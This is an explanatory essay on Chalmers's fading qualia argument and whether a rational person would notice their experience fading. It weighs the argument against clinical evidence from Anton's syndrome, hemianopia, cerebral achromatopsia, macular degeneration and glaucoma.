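# Would a person notice their experience fading? Anosognosia, blindsight, change blindness and the limits of introspection

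## What does it mean to say a person would notice fading experience?

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment about the physical basis of conscious experience. Experience here means what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel, such as the look of a red shirt or the throb of a headache. Philosophers call these qualities "qualia". Many people think experience depends in some lawful way on the brain, but there is much less agreement about which features of the brain matter. Some think the biochemistry matters, so that a computer could never have experiences however well it was organized. Others think only the pattern of cause and effect matters. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the second view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). His argument depends on the claim that a rational person with nothing wrong with them could not lose much of their experience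 and go on believing that it was all still there.

Neurologists and psychologists have described people who seem to be badly wrong about what they see. Whether these cases count against Chalmers depends on exactly what he claimed.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A system's functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs. Chalmers specifies it by giving the number of components, the number of possible states for each, and the rules by which each component's state depends on the inputs and on the earlier states of all the components. Further rules link those states to the system's outputs. The specification does not include what the components are made of, so neurons and silicon chips could in principle have the same organization.

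A brain's functional organization can be described at many levels of detail. Describing it as two interacting hemispheres is possible but too coarse to be useful. Chalmers picks a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and uses single neurons as his working example. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at this level and are in corresponding states at the same time. Without the second condition, a sleeping person might count as an isomorph of their waking twin. Functional isomorphs behave alike and give the same reports about themselves. Chalmers's thesis is that they also have the same experiences.

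Many people find this hard to accept. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle do the job of the neurons in a brain, and he thought it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce a mind, and yet they do. Because intuition doesn't settle the disagreement, he offers the replacement scenario as a way to resolve it.

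Suppose, as the opponent claims, that a silicon isomorph of some conscious person, called Robot, has no experience at all. Suppose we then replace one of the person's neurons with a chip. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron used to receive, computes the neuron's response, and sends the surrounding neurons the same signals that the neuron would have sent. If we replace a neighbouring neuron as well, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, with no chemistry between them. As the group of chips grows, biological signalling remains only at its edge and among the neurons beyond it. Once every neuron has been replaced, no biology is left and the system is a copy of Robot.

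Nobody can perform this operation, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require anyone to. His thesis covers only systems that share a brain's organization. If silicon could never do a neuron's work, no silicon system would have that organization, so silicon could not provide a counterexample to the thesis.

The first system in the row has rich experience and the last, by supposition, has none. Chalmers imagines the original person at a basketball game, among shouting fans, with a headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe, a system about halfway along the row, is at the same game. Where the original person experiences bright red, Joe experiences a faded pink, and many shades that look different to the original person look the same to him. He experiences the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and the headache as a slight twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the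 original person, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise.

Joe's reports, abilities and experience need separate descriptions. He says he is experiencing bright red, and he can tell subtly different wavelengths of light apart as well as the original person can, but his experience is pale and nearly uniform. In an ordinary spectator the three match, so people rarely distinguish them.

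### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of a conscious person, Robot, could lack experience entirely.
2. A series of small replacements leads from the person to Robot, and every system in the series has the same functional organization.
3. Somewhere along the series, either experience disappears all at once or it passes through weaker stages on the way to nothing.
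4. Experience does not disappear all at once.
5. So there could be a system like Joe, who is conscious, rational and unimpaired, and whose experience is far weaker than he believes and reports.
6. No conscious, rational, unimpaired subject is systematically wrong about its own experience. (This is the noticing premise.)
7. So there could not be a system like Joe, and the supposition in step 1 is false. Robot has experiences too.

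Speaks's (2018) course handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* condenses this into two premises: if absent qualia are empirically possible, then so are fading qualia; and fading qualia are not empirically possible. The second rests entirely on the noticing premise. "Empirically possible" means compatible with the laws of nature, and every "could" in the list has that meaning.

In defence of step 4, Chalmers argues that if experience vanished all at once, replacing one neuron with a chip, or even a few molecules with others, could eliminate a whole field of experience. He finds this implausible because the known fundamental laws contain no such jumps, and because any particular point for the jump, such as when half or three quarters of the neurons had been replaced, would be arbitrary.

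Step 3 is also open to doubt. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that there is no sharp line between a brain and a mixture of neurons and chips. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as a pale pink one. So no one in the series is both determinately conscious and wrong about what he experiences, and someone can accept the noticing premise while denying that Robot is conscious. This reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that its parts are conscious only as parts of a whole, and both assumptions are disputed.

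A critic who rejects both assumptions has to address the premise that a person would notice their experience fading. This premise matters because the argument bears on whether a system not made of neurons, such as a computer, could be conscious.

### Two senses of "notice"

The argument is incoherent if we read its premise as a prediction that someone whose neurons were being replaced would realize their experience was fading and speak up, because Joe cannot speak up.

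In the functional sense, noticing something is a change in processing. Attention shifts, a new belief forms, or the person hesitates or exclaims. Joe can't notice his experience fading in this sense, because each chip passes on what the old neuron would have passed on. His processing therefore runs exactly as the original person's does, and the original person notices nothing because nothing has happened to him. Mogensen likewise says that Joe is in no position to notice anything, provided that noticing is a kind of cognitive processing determined by functional organization.

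Chalmers says that there is "no room" in Joe for a new belief. Joe's remaining neurons do what they did before, and the chips do the work of the neurons they replaced. Unless beliefs can be independent of everything that goes on in the head, Joe can't form the belief that the colours have gone. Chalmers gives the same answer to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a patient inwardly aware of going blind while his voice kept naming red objects.

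The condition about processing needs care because some philosophers, including Chalmers, think an experience can be part of a person's judgement about it. If so, Joe's judgement would differ from the original person's because his experience does. Vacchablogga's *fading qualia*, an anonymous blog post, contains a way around this, which is to make the weaker assumption that functional organization determines whether a person judges their experience to have changed. Then, even if Chalmers is right about judgement, Joe will never think that his experience has changed.

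In the other sense of "notice", a person notices their experience when their beliefs about it are roughly true, so that if the experience grew weaker, the beliefs would change with it. Joe fails to notice in this sense too, but here the failure is what makes him strange. According to the noticing premise, such failures do not occur in a rational, unimpaired subject. Chalmers accepts that Joe would be oblivious if he existed, but concludes that Joe does not exist and that the person halfway through the replacement would still experience bright red.

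### A regularity, with exceptions

In 1995 Chalmers granted that fading qualia "may be logically possible", and a year later, in *The Conscious Mind*, he said that they are. His objection to them is that nothing in our experience of conscious beings suggests that cases like Joe's occur, and a good deal suggests that they don't. The noticing premise is therefore a claim about how the world happens to work, like a claim about gravity, and evidence about actual people can count for or against it.

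The book divides the regularity into two principles. The "reliability principle" is that people's judgements about their own experiences are by and large correct, and the "detectability principle" is that someone who has an experience can generally form a judgement about it. Joe would violate both, since he believes he is experiencing bright red when he is not, and he cannot form any belief about the pale pink he is experiencing.

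Chalmers calls these regularities that allow exceptions. A distracted person may mistake a loud noise for a pain, or someone may call a crimson experience maroon because they don't fully grasp the words. People may not notice experiences that are very brief or occur during sleep. Illness or brain damage can produce much larger errors, and he includes people who deny their own blindness in this group because he thinks their reasoning is impaired. Only a large and lasting error in someone to whom none of these exceptions applies would threaten his view.

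He offers fairly little positive evidence. He says he will not justify the two principles in detail, and relies on how things seem in one's own case, on common sense, and on the thought that no theory of consciousness could get started if people's judgements about their experience were worthless. These are reasons to trust such judgements in general, in creatures like us, but they may not apply to Joe. As Vacchablogga points out, every person on record has had a brain of ordinary human tissue, so the record fits equally well with the narrower principle that only beings made of that tissue are reliable about their experience. Human evidence may be able to undermine the noticing premise, but it is much less able to establish it for half-silicon subjects.

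Chalmers contrasts Joe with ordinary cases of reduced experience to show what is odd about him. Someone falling asleep has less and less experience, but they also respond less, and they do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs have poorer colour experience than we do, and they are also worse at telling colours apart. In both cases ability is reduced along with experience, whereas Joe's abilities stay the same as his experience fades.

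### Four conditions for a real Joe

A living person would therefore have to meet four conditions to count as a real counterpart of Joe.

1. Their experience is reduced. They are still conscious, but some of their experience is missing or much weaker. Total loss would not do: Chalmers allows that Robot might be wrong about everything, since "there is nobody in there to be wrong".
2. Their beliefs and reports say that it is not. They sincerely take their experience to be as full as ever. The person falling asleep fails here.
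3. Their reasoning is sound. They are not deluded, confused or distracted, and they draw sensible conclusions from what they know.
4. All their other functions are intact. They can still do everything they could do before, including telling apart the things whose difference they no longer experience.

The same four conditions apply to every patient and experiment described below, and they are hard to satisfy together. There is no "experience meter", as Chalmers puts it, so researchers usually find out what someone is experiencing by asking. That method fails under the second condition, because the person's answers are what is in doubt. Researchers could instead look for something the person can no longer do, such as name an object held in front of them, but a lost ability violates the fourth condition. A person who fully met all four conditions would give an examiner no sign that anything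 was missing.

Real cases can therefore only come close, and it matters which condition they miss. Chalmers would not be surprised by a patient who has lost sight, denies it, and reasons badly about everything else. But a patient who denied their blindness while thinking clearly would be a serious exception to the regularity he relies on, even if they bumped into furniture. He could still answer that the patient's loss of function explains the mistake, and that Joe has lost no function.

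## Why do some blind people say they can see?

Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Neurologists call this Anton's syndrome, after Gabriel Anton, who described a patient in detail in 1899. It is a form of anosognosia, which means unawareness of one's own impairment, usually after brain damage. Chalmers sets these patients aside because he thinks their reasoning is impaired. The case records support this for many patients, but not clearly for all, and they don't establish what the patients are experiencing.

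### What the patients say and do

The oldest known description comes from the Roman philosopher Seneca. In a letter quoted in The Ophthalmologist's *Looking Beyond the Seen* (2023), he describes Harpaste, a slave in his household who had suddenly gone blind. She did not know it, and kept asking her attendant to move her to another room because hers was too dark. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a 2025 review, dates the earliest modern reports to 1885, when the neurologist Constantin von Monakow described unawareness of blindness after brain damage, and to Anton's 1899 paper. McGlynn and Schacter's *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (1989) reports that one of von Monakow's patients, a 70-year-old man, often thought he was in a dark hall.

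Bayne's chapter *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* quotes an English translation of Anton's case of a 56-year-old woman. She complained a good deal about other things and acknowledged her trouble with language, but she was almost unaffected by the loss of her sight. When someone put an object in front of her, she reached out to touch it without trying to look at it. Anton thought that she, like many blind people, had become "an experienced guesser". She calmly confirmed that she could see the objects, although almost daily examinations showed that she could not.

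*Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg and colleagues, 1995) describes H.S., a 46-year-old woman who had lost her sight after strokes on both sides of the brain. Bayne reproduces part of an examination. The examiner jingled some keys and asked what they might be, and H.S. suggested a key. He then moved the keys silently under the table and asked what the object looked like. She described a big ring at the top and a dark "key-bit" below it. When she heard scissors opening and shutting, she guessed what they were and said she saw them "only vaguely". After the examiner hid them, she described the handles and blades and said she was seeing them. On another occasion she mistook a comb for a small exercise book. The examiner asked whether the image might come from her memory, with no exercise book there at all, but she maintained that she saw one.

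Other patients insist they can see but describe nothing. In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024) recount a case from the neurologist D. N. Levine, whose patient could not say how many fingers the doctor was holding up. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, the patient raised his voice and answered, "I can see well!!!"

### Damage, onset and recovery

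In most cases the blindness is cortical, meaning it comes from damage to both occipital lobes, the regions at the back of the brain that process vision. The eyes still work, and the pupils still narrow in bright light. The usual cause is a stroke, so the blindness tends to come on suddenly. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe a typical patient, a woman of 83 who walked into objects, denied that she was blind and made up descriptions of her surroundings. Doctors call this confabulation, which means making things up without intending to deceive.

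Damage to the pathway between the eyes and the visual cortex can occasionally produce the syndrome too, for instance when a frontal tumour presses on it. Michel and colleagues note that these patients tend to have prefrontal damage as well, which can affect thinking and behaviour and makes their cases harder to interpret.

People with cortical blindness do not always deny it. In *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, Yew and colleagues (2014) describe a man of 57 who could perceive only light after strokes in both occipital lobes. He did not deny his blindness until a second set of strokes five years later. His case shows that the denial involves something beyond loss of sight.

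Awareness of the blindness usually returns slowly, over days or weeks and in some cases years. In several cases it returned as vision partly recovered. In a recent example, *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026) followed a 61-year-old man for 28 months. He had old damage at the back of his brain on the left, and then a large bleed on the right. Five days after admission he said that he could see, but when a doctor showed him a pair of scissors he reported a white coat. About a month later he could identify objects held close to his face, and he admitted that his vision was reduced. He denied any loss when it was nearly total and admitted it once it had lessened, which is the reverse of what one would expect if people could directly observe how much they see.

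### A small and uneven record

Published cases are rare. For *Insights into Anton Syndrome* (2024), Atallah, Badary and colleagues searched three databases with no date limit and found 64 studies describing 72 patients, aged 6 to 96. Stroke was the cause in 40.3 per cent. The Ophthalmologist gives an older count of 28 cases published between 1965 and 2016. The 2024 review included only full-text studies in English, so it would have missed much of the early German and French literature in which doctors first worked out the syndrome.

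With numbers like these, nobody can say how common the syndrome is among people with cortical blindness. Doctors also tend to publish cases they find remarkable, which probably favours patients who describe imaginary objects over those who just say that their eyes are fine. Definitions are inconsistent too. The 72-patient review defines the syndrome by denial of blindness, yet lists unawareness of the visual loss in only 90.3 per cent of its patients. McGlynn and Schacter complain that many reports of unawareness, in this and other conditions, give little or no account of how the doctor established it. A typical report records one or two answers given at the bedside, and the reader has to work out from them what the patient believed.

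### No visual experience and a false belief

The simplest reading is that these patients have no visual experience but falsely believe they do. The evidence that the experience is gone is indirect. Patients cannot name, count or avoid what is in front of them, and in some the cortex that receives signals from the eyes is almost entirely destroyed. Levine's patient fits this reading well because he maintained that his sight was good but did not claim to see any particular number of fingers. According to Michel and colleagues, many patients, like him, do not describe things that aren't there.

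The belief also seems genuine, since people who were pretending for the examiner would not walk into furniture. In 1942 the neurologists Raney and Nielsen described a woman who denied her blindness for a year and then suddenly exclaimed, "My God, I am blind!" Her exclamation suggests that she had not known until then.

When someone says "I can see", they usually mean that they can find out about their surroundings by looking. A patient can be wrong about that ability without having formed any view of what their experience is like. Harpaste complained that her rooms were too dark, but someone who correctly judged that she was seeing nothing, and wrongly blamed the lighting, would say the same. The same goes for von Monakow's patient in his dark hall. McGlynn and Schacter mention a man, described by Weber in 1942, who claimed to see everything but thought it was night in broad daylight. These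 patients are wrong about the world, and may be roughly right about their experience. Levine's patient blamed nothing outside himself, so he is a better example of someone wrong about his own experience. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, counts the syndrome as a failure of introspection and uses it against an argument about self-knowledge.

### Imagery mistaken for sight

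That reading doesn't fit H.S. well, because she described too much detail. Goldenberg and colleagues could often trace what she claimed to see to something she had just heard or touched, which she had apparently turned into a mental picture. They suggest that she may have confused such pictures with sight. When they tested her imagery separately, she correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects, even though a brain scan had shown that her primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, was almost completely destroyed. Chatterjee and Southwood (1995), in *Cortical blindness and visual imagery*, reached a similar result with three cortically blind patients and concluded that people do not need primary visual cortex to picture things from memory.

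Doctors have long suspected that some blind people mistake mental images or other sensations for sight. McGlynn and Schacter describe a 74-year-old man, reported by Redlich and Bonvicini in 1907, who admitted to seeing poorly but blamed the lighting. He had excellent visual imagery, which may have convinced him that he was seeing. In an early account quoted by Michel and colleagues, the patient hears someone strike a match, or feels its warmth, and believes that he sees it.

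If this is right, H.S. was having visual experiences, as she thought, but she mistook their source and so was wrong about what was on the table. How wrong she was about the experiences themselves depends on how vivid the imagery was. If it was as vivid as ordinary sight, "I am seeing scissors" described her experience fairly accurately. But if it was faint, as most people's mental pictures are, and she took it for full sight, she believed a weak experience to be strong, as Joe does. Her answers don't settle which it was, because she said she saw the scissors only vaguely and then, when they were under the table, agreed without qualification that she was seeing them.

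Imagery cannot be the whole explanation. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and have elaborate visual hallucinations, but they know that their sight is impaired. A patient with Anton's syndrome would therefore also have to lack what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell images the brain has generated from signals that come through the eyes. If imagery were hiding the blindness, one would also expect recovering patients to say that the pictures had stopped, or that they realized they had been imagining things, but Michel and colleagues find no specific reports of either. They accept imagery as the explanation for some patients, mainly those who describe complex scenes.

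Bayne adds that H.S. couldn't use her images to find or handle anything, and that she should have realized from this that they were not sight. This objection is to her reasoning, so it holds however vivid the images were. Even if she mistook imagery for sight, it seems that a person thinking clearly would not have done so for long.

### Claims with no settled belief behind them

Some patients repeatedly change their minds about whether they can see, or seem never to have decided. Redlich and Bonvicini described a man of 21 with a brain tumour. An examiner who questioned him patiently could get him to say that his eyes were bad and then that he was blind, but straight afterwards he would claim to be completely healthy. In 1920 the neurologist Bychowski described a soldier of 30 who had been blinded by a bullet through the back of the head. The soldier said he read the newspapers, and when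 asked what was in them he always answered that they were about the war, as usual. When asked to read aloud, he would say he had a headache, wasn't in the mood, or needed a good pair of glasses, though he had not needed glasses before his injury. Under pressure he sometimes quietly admitted that his sight was poor, but at the next question he went back to the excuses.

Other patients say they can see but behave as if they are blind. *Confusion in Acute Occipital Infarcts*, a case report from 2026, describes a woman who felt around her table to find things, as a blind person would. When staff asked, she denied being unable to see and described objects or people around the room. Anton's patient likewise reached for objects while saying she saw them. Anton wrote of "dim knowledge" in such cases, meaning that the patient is in some way aware of the impairment.

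On this reading, the patient says "I can see" when asked, but the claim has little connection with the rest of what she thinks and does, so there may be no definite answer to whether she believes it. If so, the case doesn't threaten Chalmers's argument, because his premise concerns what people believe about their experience and this patient has only made a false report.

Bayne, who discusses dim knowledge mainly in people who deny that they are paralysed, offers two less drastic explanations. Some patients may be aware that they can't do certain things but fail to draw the obvious conclusion. Others may be aware of their condition during some tasks but not others, such as when copying a drawing but not when answering a question. A patient may also forget. The man of 21 had severe amnesia, and may have sincerely believed that he was blind, forgotten it, and then sincerely believed that he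 was well. Amnesia is a less likely explanation for the soldier, because the report on him records no memory defect.

Other evidence suggests that some patients hold a stable belief. H.S. kept to her exercise book even when the examiner offered her an easy way out. The woman who denied her blindness for a year did not waver, as far as the record goes. Michel and colleagues say that patients who become aware of their blindness do not usually lapse back into denial, although in several older cases, including the soldier's, the patient went back and forth.

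No single explanation fits every patient, and the name "Anton's syndrome" probably covers several conditions. In 1951 Nobile and Dagata divided patients with cortical blindness who seem unaware of it into four groups: those who never mention the loss and seem unconcerned, those who deny it and blame something like a dark room, those who lucidly describe what they apparently believe they see, and those who are confused and mentally deteriorating. Levine's patient most plausibly had a false belief, H.S. had misleading imagery, and the soldier had no settled view.

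### Memory and reasoning

Most patients in the older literature clearly do not meet the condition of sound reasoning. All six patients Redlich and Dorsey reported in 1945 had at least moderate intellectual decline and trouble finding words. They were generally disoriented, with poor memories and a tendency to confabulate.

Two patients provide better evidence, because doctors could compare the same person in different mental states. In 1948, Hemphill and Klein described a 35-year-old woman who had been blind for 14 years and had known it. When she became confused and began to lose her memory, she insisted that she could see, and described people and objects she believed were present. She also denied that anything was wrong with her legs, which she could not move, and told stories of walks she said she had taken. Bergman (1957) described a man who denied his blindness when he was most disoriented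 and admitted it when he was oriented. Both patients' denial came with confusion, so they do not seem to be exceptions to anything Chalmers says.

Redlich and Dorsey nevertheless thought that intellectual decline alone could not explain the denial, and doctors found little or no decline in a few patients. The clearest example is Bychowski's soldier, who had no recorded defect of intellect, memory or attention. In 1946, Sandifer described two young children with brain tumours who were totally blind but did not admit it. They showed no signs of confusion or intellectual impairment, and Sandifer attributed their denial to immaturity and the vivid imagery of childhood. The 61-year-old man in the 2026 report could give his name, the hospital and the month, and could follow simple commands, on the day he mistook scissors for a white coat.

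These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Ferreira and colleagues had no formal neuropsychological test results and could not rule out delirium, a state of fluctuating confusion that is common after brain injury. Knowing the month is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. The soldier's doctor noted no defect, but a case history from 1920 is less thorough than a modern battery of tests. The woman who felt around her table did take the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, and scored 0 out of 30, but her blindness made the score hard to interpret.

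According to the noticing premise, no rational person is badly wrong about their experience. A fair test of this needs evidence about how a patient reasons on subjects other than their sight. The denial of blindness isn't enough to show poor reasoning, even though a man who keeps bumping into things and has never managed to read out a line of his newspaper has every reason to conclude that he can't see. If being badly wrong were enough to make someone irrational, the premise would be true by definition, and no patient could count against it. Published reports seldom contain much evidence about patients' reasoning on other subjects. Michel and colleagues say only that cognitive deficits may not always contribute to the unawareness.

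### The four conditions

On the false-belief reading, patients with Anton's syndrome meet the condition that experience is reduced, because they are conscious and can hear, feel and hold conversations but have lost one whole sense. On the imagery reading, it is uncertain how much experience they have lost. Levine's patient and H.S. meet the condition that beliefs and reports deny the loss. Harpaste, who complained of the dark, does not, and the soldier may not. Most of the documented patients did not reason soundly, and the rest have not been shown to.

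None of these patients meet the condition that all other functions are intact, because they have lost sight itself. H.S. cannot tell a comb from an exercise book, so Chalmers can attribute her mistaken claim that she can see to lost function. He could not explain Joe's mistake that way, because Joe's functions are intact.

One patient kept more of his functions but made the opposite claim, that he was completely blind. Hartmann and colleagues reported his case in 1991 as "inverse Anton's syndrome". He bought and sold horses, and said that he judged them "by their sound and their feel". Tests showed that he could still see in part of the upper right of his visual field, where he could name objects, colours and famous faces. When told of this, he still denied having any visual experience and said that he recognized things by feel. He was not disoriented, and his doctors could find no motive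 for the denial. Bayne, who discusses the case, finds it most natural to suppose that the man had visual experiences and could not tell that he had them, which would be an exception to Chalmers's detectability principle. But Bayne also allows that the remaining vision may have been unconscious, in which case the man was right that he had no visual experience.

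## Can clear-headed people lose part of their senses without noticing?

Partial losses of sight are more common than Anton's syndrome, and people who seem to think clearly often fail to notice them. Michel and colleagues gathered evidence about people who had lost colour vision, half of their visual field, or the centre or edges of their sight. Many of these people accept the loss when a doctor demonstrates it. This suggests that they reason better than most patients who deny total blindness, which makes their cases a harder test for the noticing premise.

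### Half of the visual field

Hemianopia, the loss of vision in one half of the visual field, usually follows a stroke at the back of the brain. Each side of the brain receives signals from both eyes about the opposite side of the world, so damage on the right removes the left half of the view in both eyes. People may bump into things on the blind side or have accidents when they change lanes, according to *Homonymous Hemianopsia*, a guide from the North American Neuro-Ophthalmology Society.

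Doctors say a patient has anosognosia for hemianopia if the patient does not notice or report the loss even when asked about it directly. H.S. described objects that weren't there, but these patients rarely do. Michel and colleagues list estimates of 19, 41, 55, 62, 85 and 88 per cent for the share of patients who are unaware. An average would mean little, because the researchers tested different kinds of patients at different times and defined unawareness differently.

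Timing seems to matter. The researchers who reported 19 per cent examined 54 patients within a week of a stroke, while those who reported 62 per cent examined theirs within 24 hours. Some patients may find out during the first few days, perhaps by walking into a door frame. Michel and colleagues conclude that more than half of patients are unaware at first. But the two groups studied different patients, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Unawareness can also last well beyond the first week. In *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, Azouvi and Peskine describe a French study of patients already in rehabilitation units, in which 46 per cent of those with damage to the right side of the brain were unaware of their visual impairments.

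The rate of unawareness also depends on which patients are studied. Among the French patients with damage on the left, only 10 per cent were unaware of their hemianopia. In *Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia*, Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues (2024) found that 12 of their 29 patients were unaware, and all 12 had damage on the right. The estimate of 88 per cent comes from *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere*, in which Bisiach and colleagues (1986) studied only people with damage on that side, so it probably overstates the rate among patients in general. But the evidence is mixed, because in another study that Azouvi and Peskine describe, by Marcel and colleagues, patients with damage on the left were unaware of hemianopia almost as often as those with damage on the right.

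Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, compares the 62 per cent of patients who were unaware of their visual loss with a study of 479 patients with visual field loss, in which 16 per cent did not complain of it. Only 10.6 per cent had no visual complaint of any kind, so some patients knew something was wrong with their sight but did not describe it as a missing area. Because people can know about a loss without mentioning it, counting those who do not complain should give a higher figure than direct questioning. It gave a lower one, so the patients or the circumstances must have differed too.

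Many patients also notice a problem but misidentify it. The NANOS guide explains that people who have lost the right half of their visual field often feel that the problem is in the right eye, although testing each eye separately shows the same loss in both. Such a person will count as aware if a researcher asks "Is anything wrong with your sight?" but may not if asked whether they have lost sight of everything on the right.

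This evidence does not establish a single true rate. Even at the lowest figures, 16 and 19 per cent, roughly one patient in six does not notice or does not mention losing half the visual field.

### Are they thinking clearly?

The study that reported 62 per cent excluded patients with psychiatric disorders, a category in which Michel and colleagues include dementia. Its researchers thought that most of their unaware patients had simply not discovered the loss, and that general cognitive impairment was only occasionally the cause.

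Unawareness can also be selective. Azouvi and Peskine report that a few of the patients Bisiach and colleagues studied were severely unaware of their visual loss but recognized their own muscle weakness with little or no difficulty. General confusion would not easily explain why someone notices a weak arm but not the loss of half the visual field.

The most direct evidence comes from Klingbeil and colleagues, who tested their 29 patients in hospital after a first stroke. The 12 unaware patients did not differ significantly from the other 17 in overall cognitive impairment, mental flexibility or memory. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a real difference. Similar scores also do not prove that either group's thinking was normal, because both had recently had a stroke.

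Klingbeil and colleagues did find one difference, in a task where patients guessed a word from five successive clues that narrowed down the answer, and rated their confidence after each guess. After the first two clues, when they still had little information, the unaware patients were more confident than both the aware patients and healthy people of similar age. The researchers suggest that overconfidence in uncertain situations contributes to the unawareness.

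A defender of Chalmers might say that these patients were not fully rational. But plenty of healthy people are overconfident, and a premise that covered only perfectly calibrated reasoners would apply to few actual people. Michel and colleagues allow that the patients may have been overconfident before their strokes. The strokes might equally have caused the overconfidence, which would strengthen the defender's reply. Klingbeil and colleagues tested each patient once, after the stroke, so their results cannot separate these possibilities.

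### A man who saw only grey

Damage to both sides of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet can destroy colour vision, a rare condition called cerebral achromatopsia. In 1888 the physician Louis Verrey described a patient who had lost colour in the right half of the visual field and didn't know it. More than a century later, doctors reported two similar patients who called objects "washed out" without realizing they had lost any colour vision.

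von Arx, Müri and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for cerebral achromatopsia*, followed a man with a complete loss over two months. When they showed him objects of various colours, he said that all of them were greyish. He was astonished to learn that his colour vision had gone, and blamed poor lighting. He still remembered what colours things have. An examiner wanted to know whether he had found it difficult to eat colourless food, and he said he had not, because "You just know what color your food is", and gave spinach as an example.

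The researchers also recorded his eye movements in three experiments, which showed that he was severely impaired in using colour in everyday tasks. As his performance steadily improved, he became increasingly aware that something was wrong. Colours stopped seeming odd to him only when his colour vision was almost normal again. The 61-year-old man who mistook scissors for a white coat also became aware of his impairment as he partly recovered.

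Joe describes a faded experience as bright, but this man said that things looked greyish, which was accurate if his experience was grey. He failed to realize that the change was in him and not in the room. His remark about spinach does not show that he also misjudged how things looked to him, because he may have been telling the examiner what colour he remembered spinach being. His case is therefore better evidence that people can misunderstand the cause of a change in their experience than that they can mistake a grey experience for a coloured one.

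It is unclear how often people with this condition fail to notice it. Von Arx and colleagues start from the usual description of patients as suffering from their disturbed sense of colour. But according to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, a clinical review, patients rarely complain, and doctors typically find the loss during an examination.

### Gaps at the centre of sight

Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) damages the central part of the retina, which people use for reading. It can leave a blind area, or scotoma, in the middle of the visual field. Because the disease damages the eye, brain damage cannot be the general explanation for patients' failure to notice the scotoma.

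Fletcher, Schuchard and Walker, in *Patient Awareness Of Binocular Central Scotomas In AMD*, questioned 153 consecutive patients on their first visit to a low-vision rehabilitation clinic. Their median age was 84, and they had had symptoms for seven years on average. Before any test could suggest an answer, the researchers asked them whether they could see any blind spots or defects, and whether any experience had led them to believe they had some. They then mapped the centre of each patient's visual field with both eyes open, by flashing a tiny red laser dot on a sheet of paper.

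They found a scotoma in 134 of the patients, and 75 of these (56 per cent) were completely unaware of it. Some unaware patients had blind areas up to 30 degrees wide, about the width of three fists side by side at arm's length, though the average was 8.6 degrees. The size of the scotoma did not predict who would be aware of it, and neither did age, sharpness of sight or length of illness. Some of the 134 had only a milder defect, in which they missed a dim dot but could see a bright one, so they were not completely blind in that area.

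The other 59 had mostly worked out from what happened around them that something was missing. Letters and numbers vanished while they were reading and then came back. One woman tried to step on a cockroach, lost it when it ran into her scotoma, and had to wait for it to come out again. Only two patients ever saw an actual gap, both just after waking. One sometimes saw a dark spot on the ceiling when opening their eyes, and it disappeared as soon as they sat up and moved about.

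Even the patients who were completely unaware of their scotoma knew they had "bad vision" and were attending a clinic because of it, but they did not know that part of the scene was missing. *The Invisibility of Scotomas I* likewise reports that people with macular degeneration often describe distortions but do not see a black patch. The patients' beliefs about their sight were therefore incomplete, which is a smaller error than that of Joe, who notices nothing wrong.

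Michel and colleagues also mention higher rates of unawareness for macular degeneration, 84 and 98 per cent. The 98 per cent comes from a population survey of elderly Koreans' awareness of cataracts and macular degeneration, and both figures probably measure whether people know they have the disease. Similarly, *Diagnostic accuracy of self-reported age-related macular degeneration* cites two studies in which only 18 and 5 per cent of people with the disease, at any stage, reported having it. But the early stages do not threaten sight, so many of these people may have had no loss to notice. The 56 per cent is a better guide to unnoticed loss, although it comes from people whose sight was already poor enough to be referred to a clinic.

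### Glaucoma and the figure of one half

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often because pressure in the eye is too high. It develops over 10 to 15 years and usually affects the edges of vision first. Michel and colleagues cite a United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that only half of people with the most common form know they have it.

That estimate is about diagnosis, so it does not show that half of the people with glaucoma have lost part of their sight without noticing. Some may be in the early stages and have no visual loss that they could notice, and others may have noticed their sight getting worse but never seen a doctor.

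To find out whether people notice losing part of their senses, researchers need to question people whose loss they have already measured. *Assessment of patient perception of glaucomatous visual field loss* reports a study in which patients described what they saw when they looked at an Amsler grid, a printed square of lines on which a gap or blur may stand out. In about one eye in five, the patient did not recognize the scotoma, the area of lost or reduced vision. Patients commonly described the affected area as blurry or missing, and reported something black or dark in only about one eye in 20. Unaware patients generally had milder disease. In earlier work, the same researchers used the grid to detect 40 per cent of eyes with mild central loss and 92 per cent of eyes with severe loss.

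Glaucoma therefore seems to differ from macular degeneration, where the size of the scotoma made no difference to awareness, but the studies also used different methods. The glaucoma patients were examining a test pattern, which made them much more likely to notice a gap than they would have been in daily life, and the study covered only the central 10 degrees of vision. Its figure of one in five may be too low for losses near the edge of vision that no one has pointed out to the patient.

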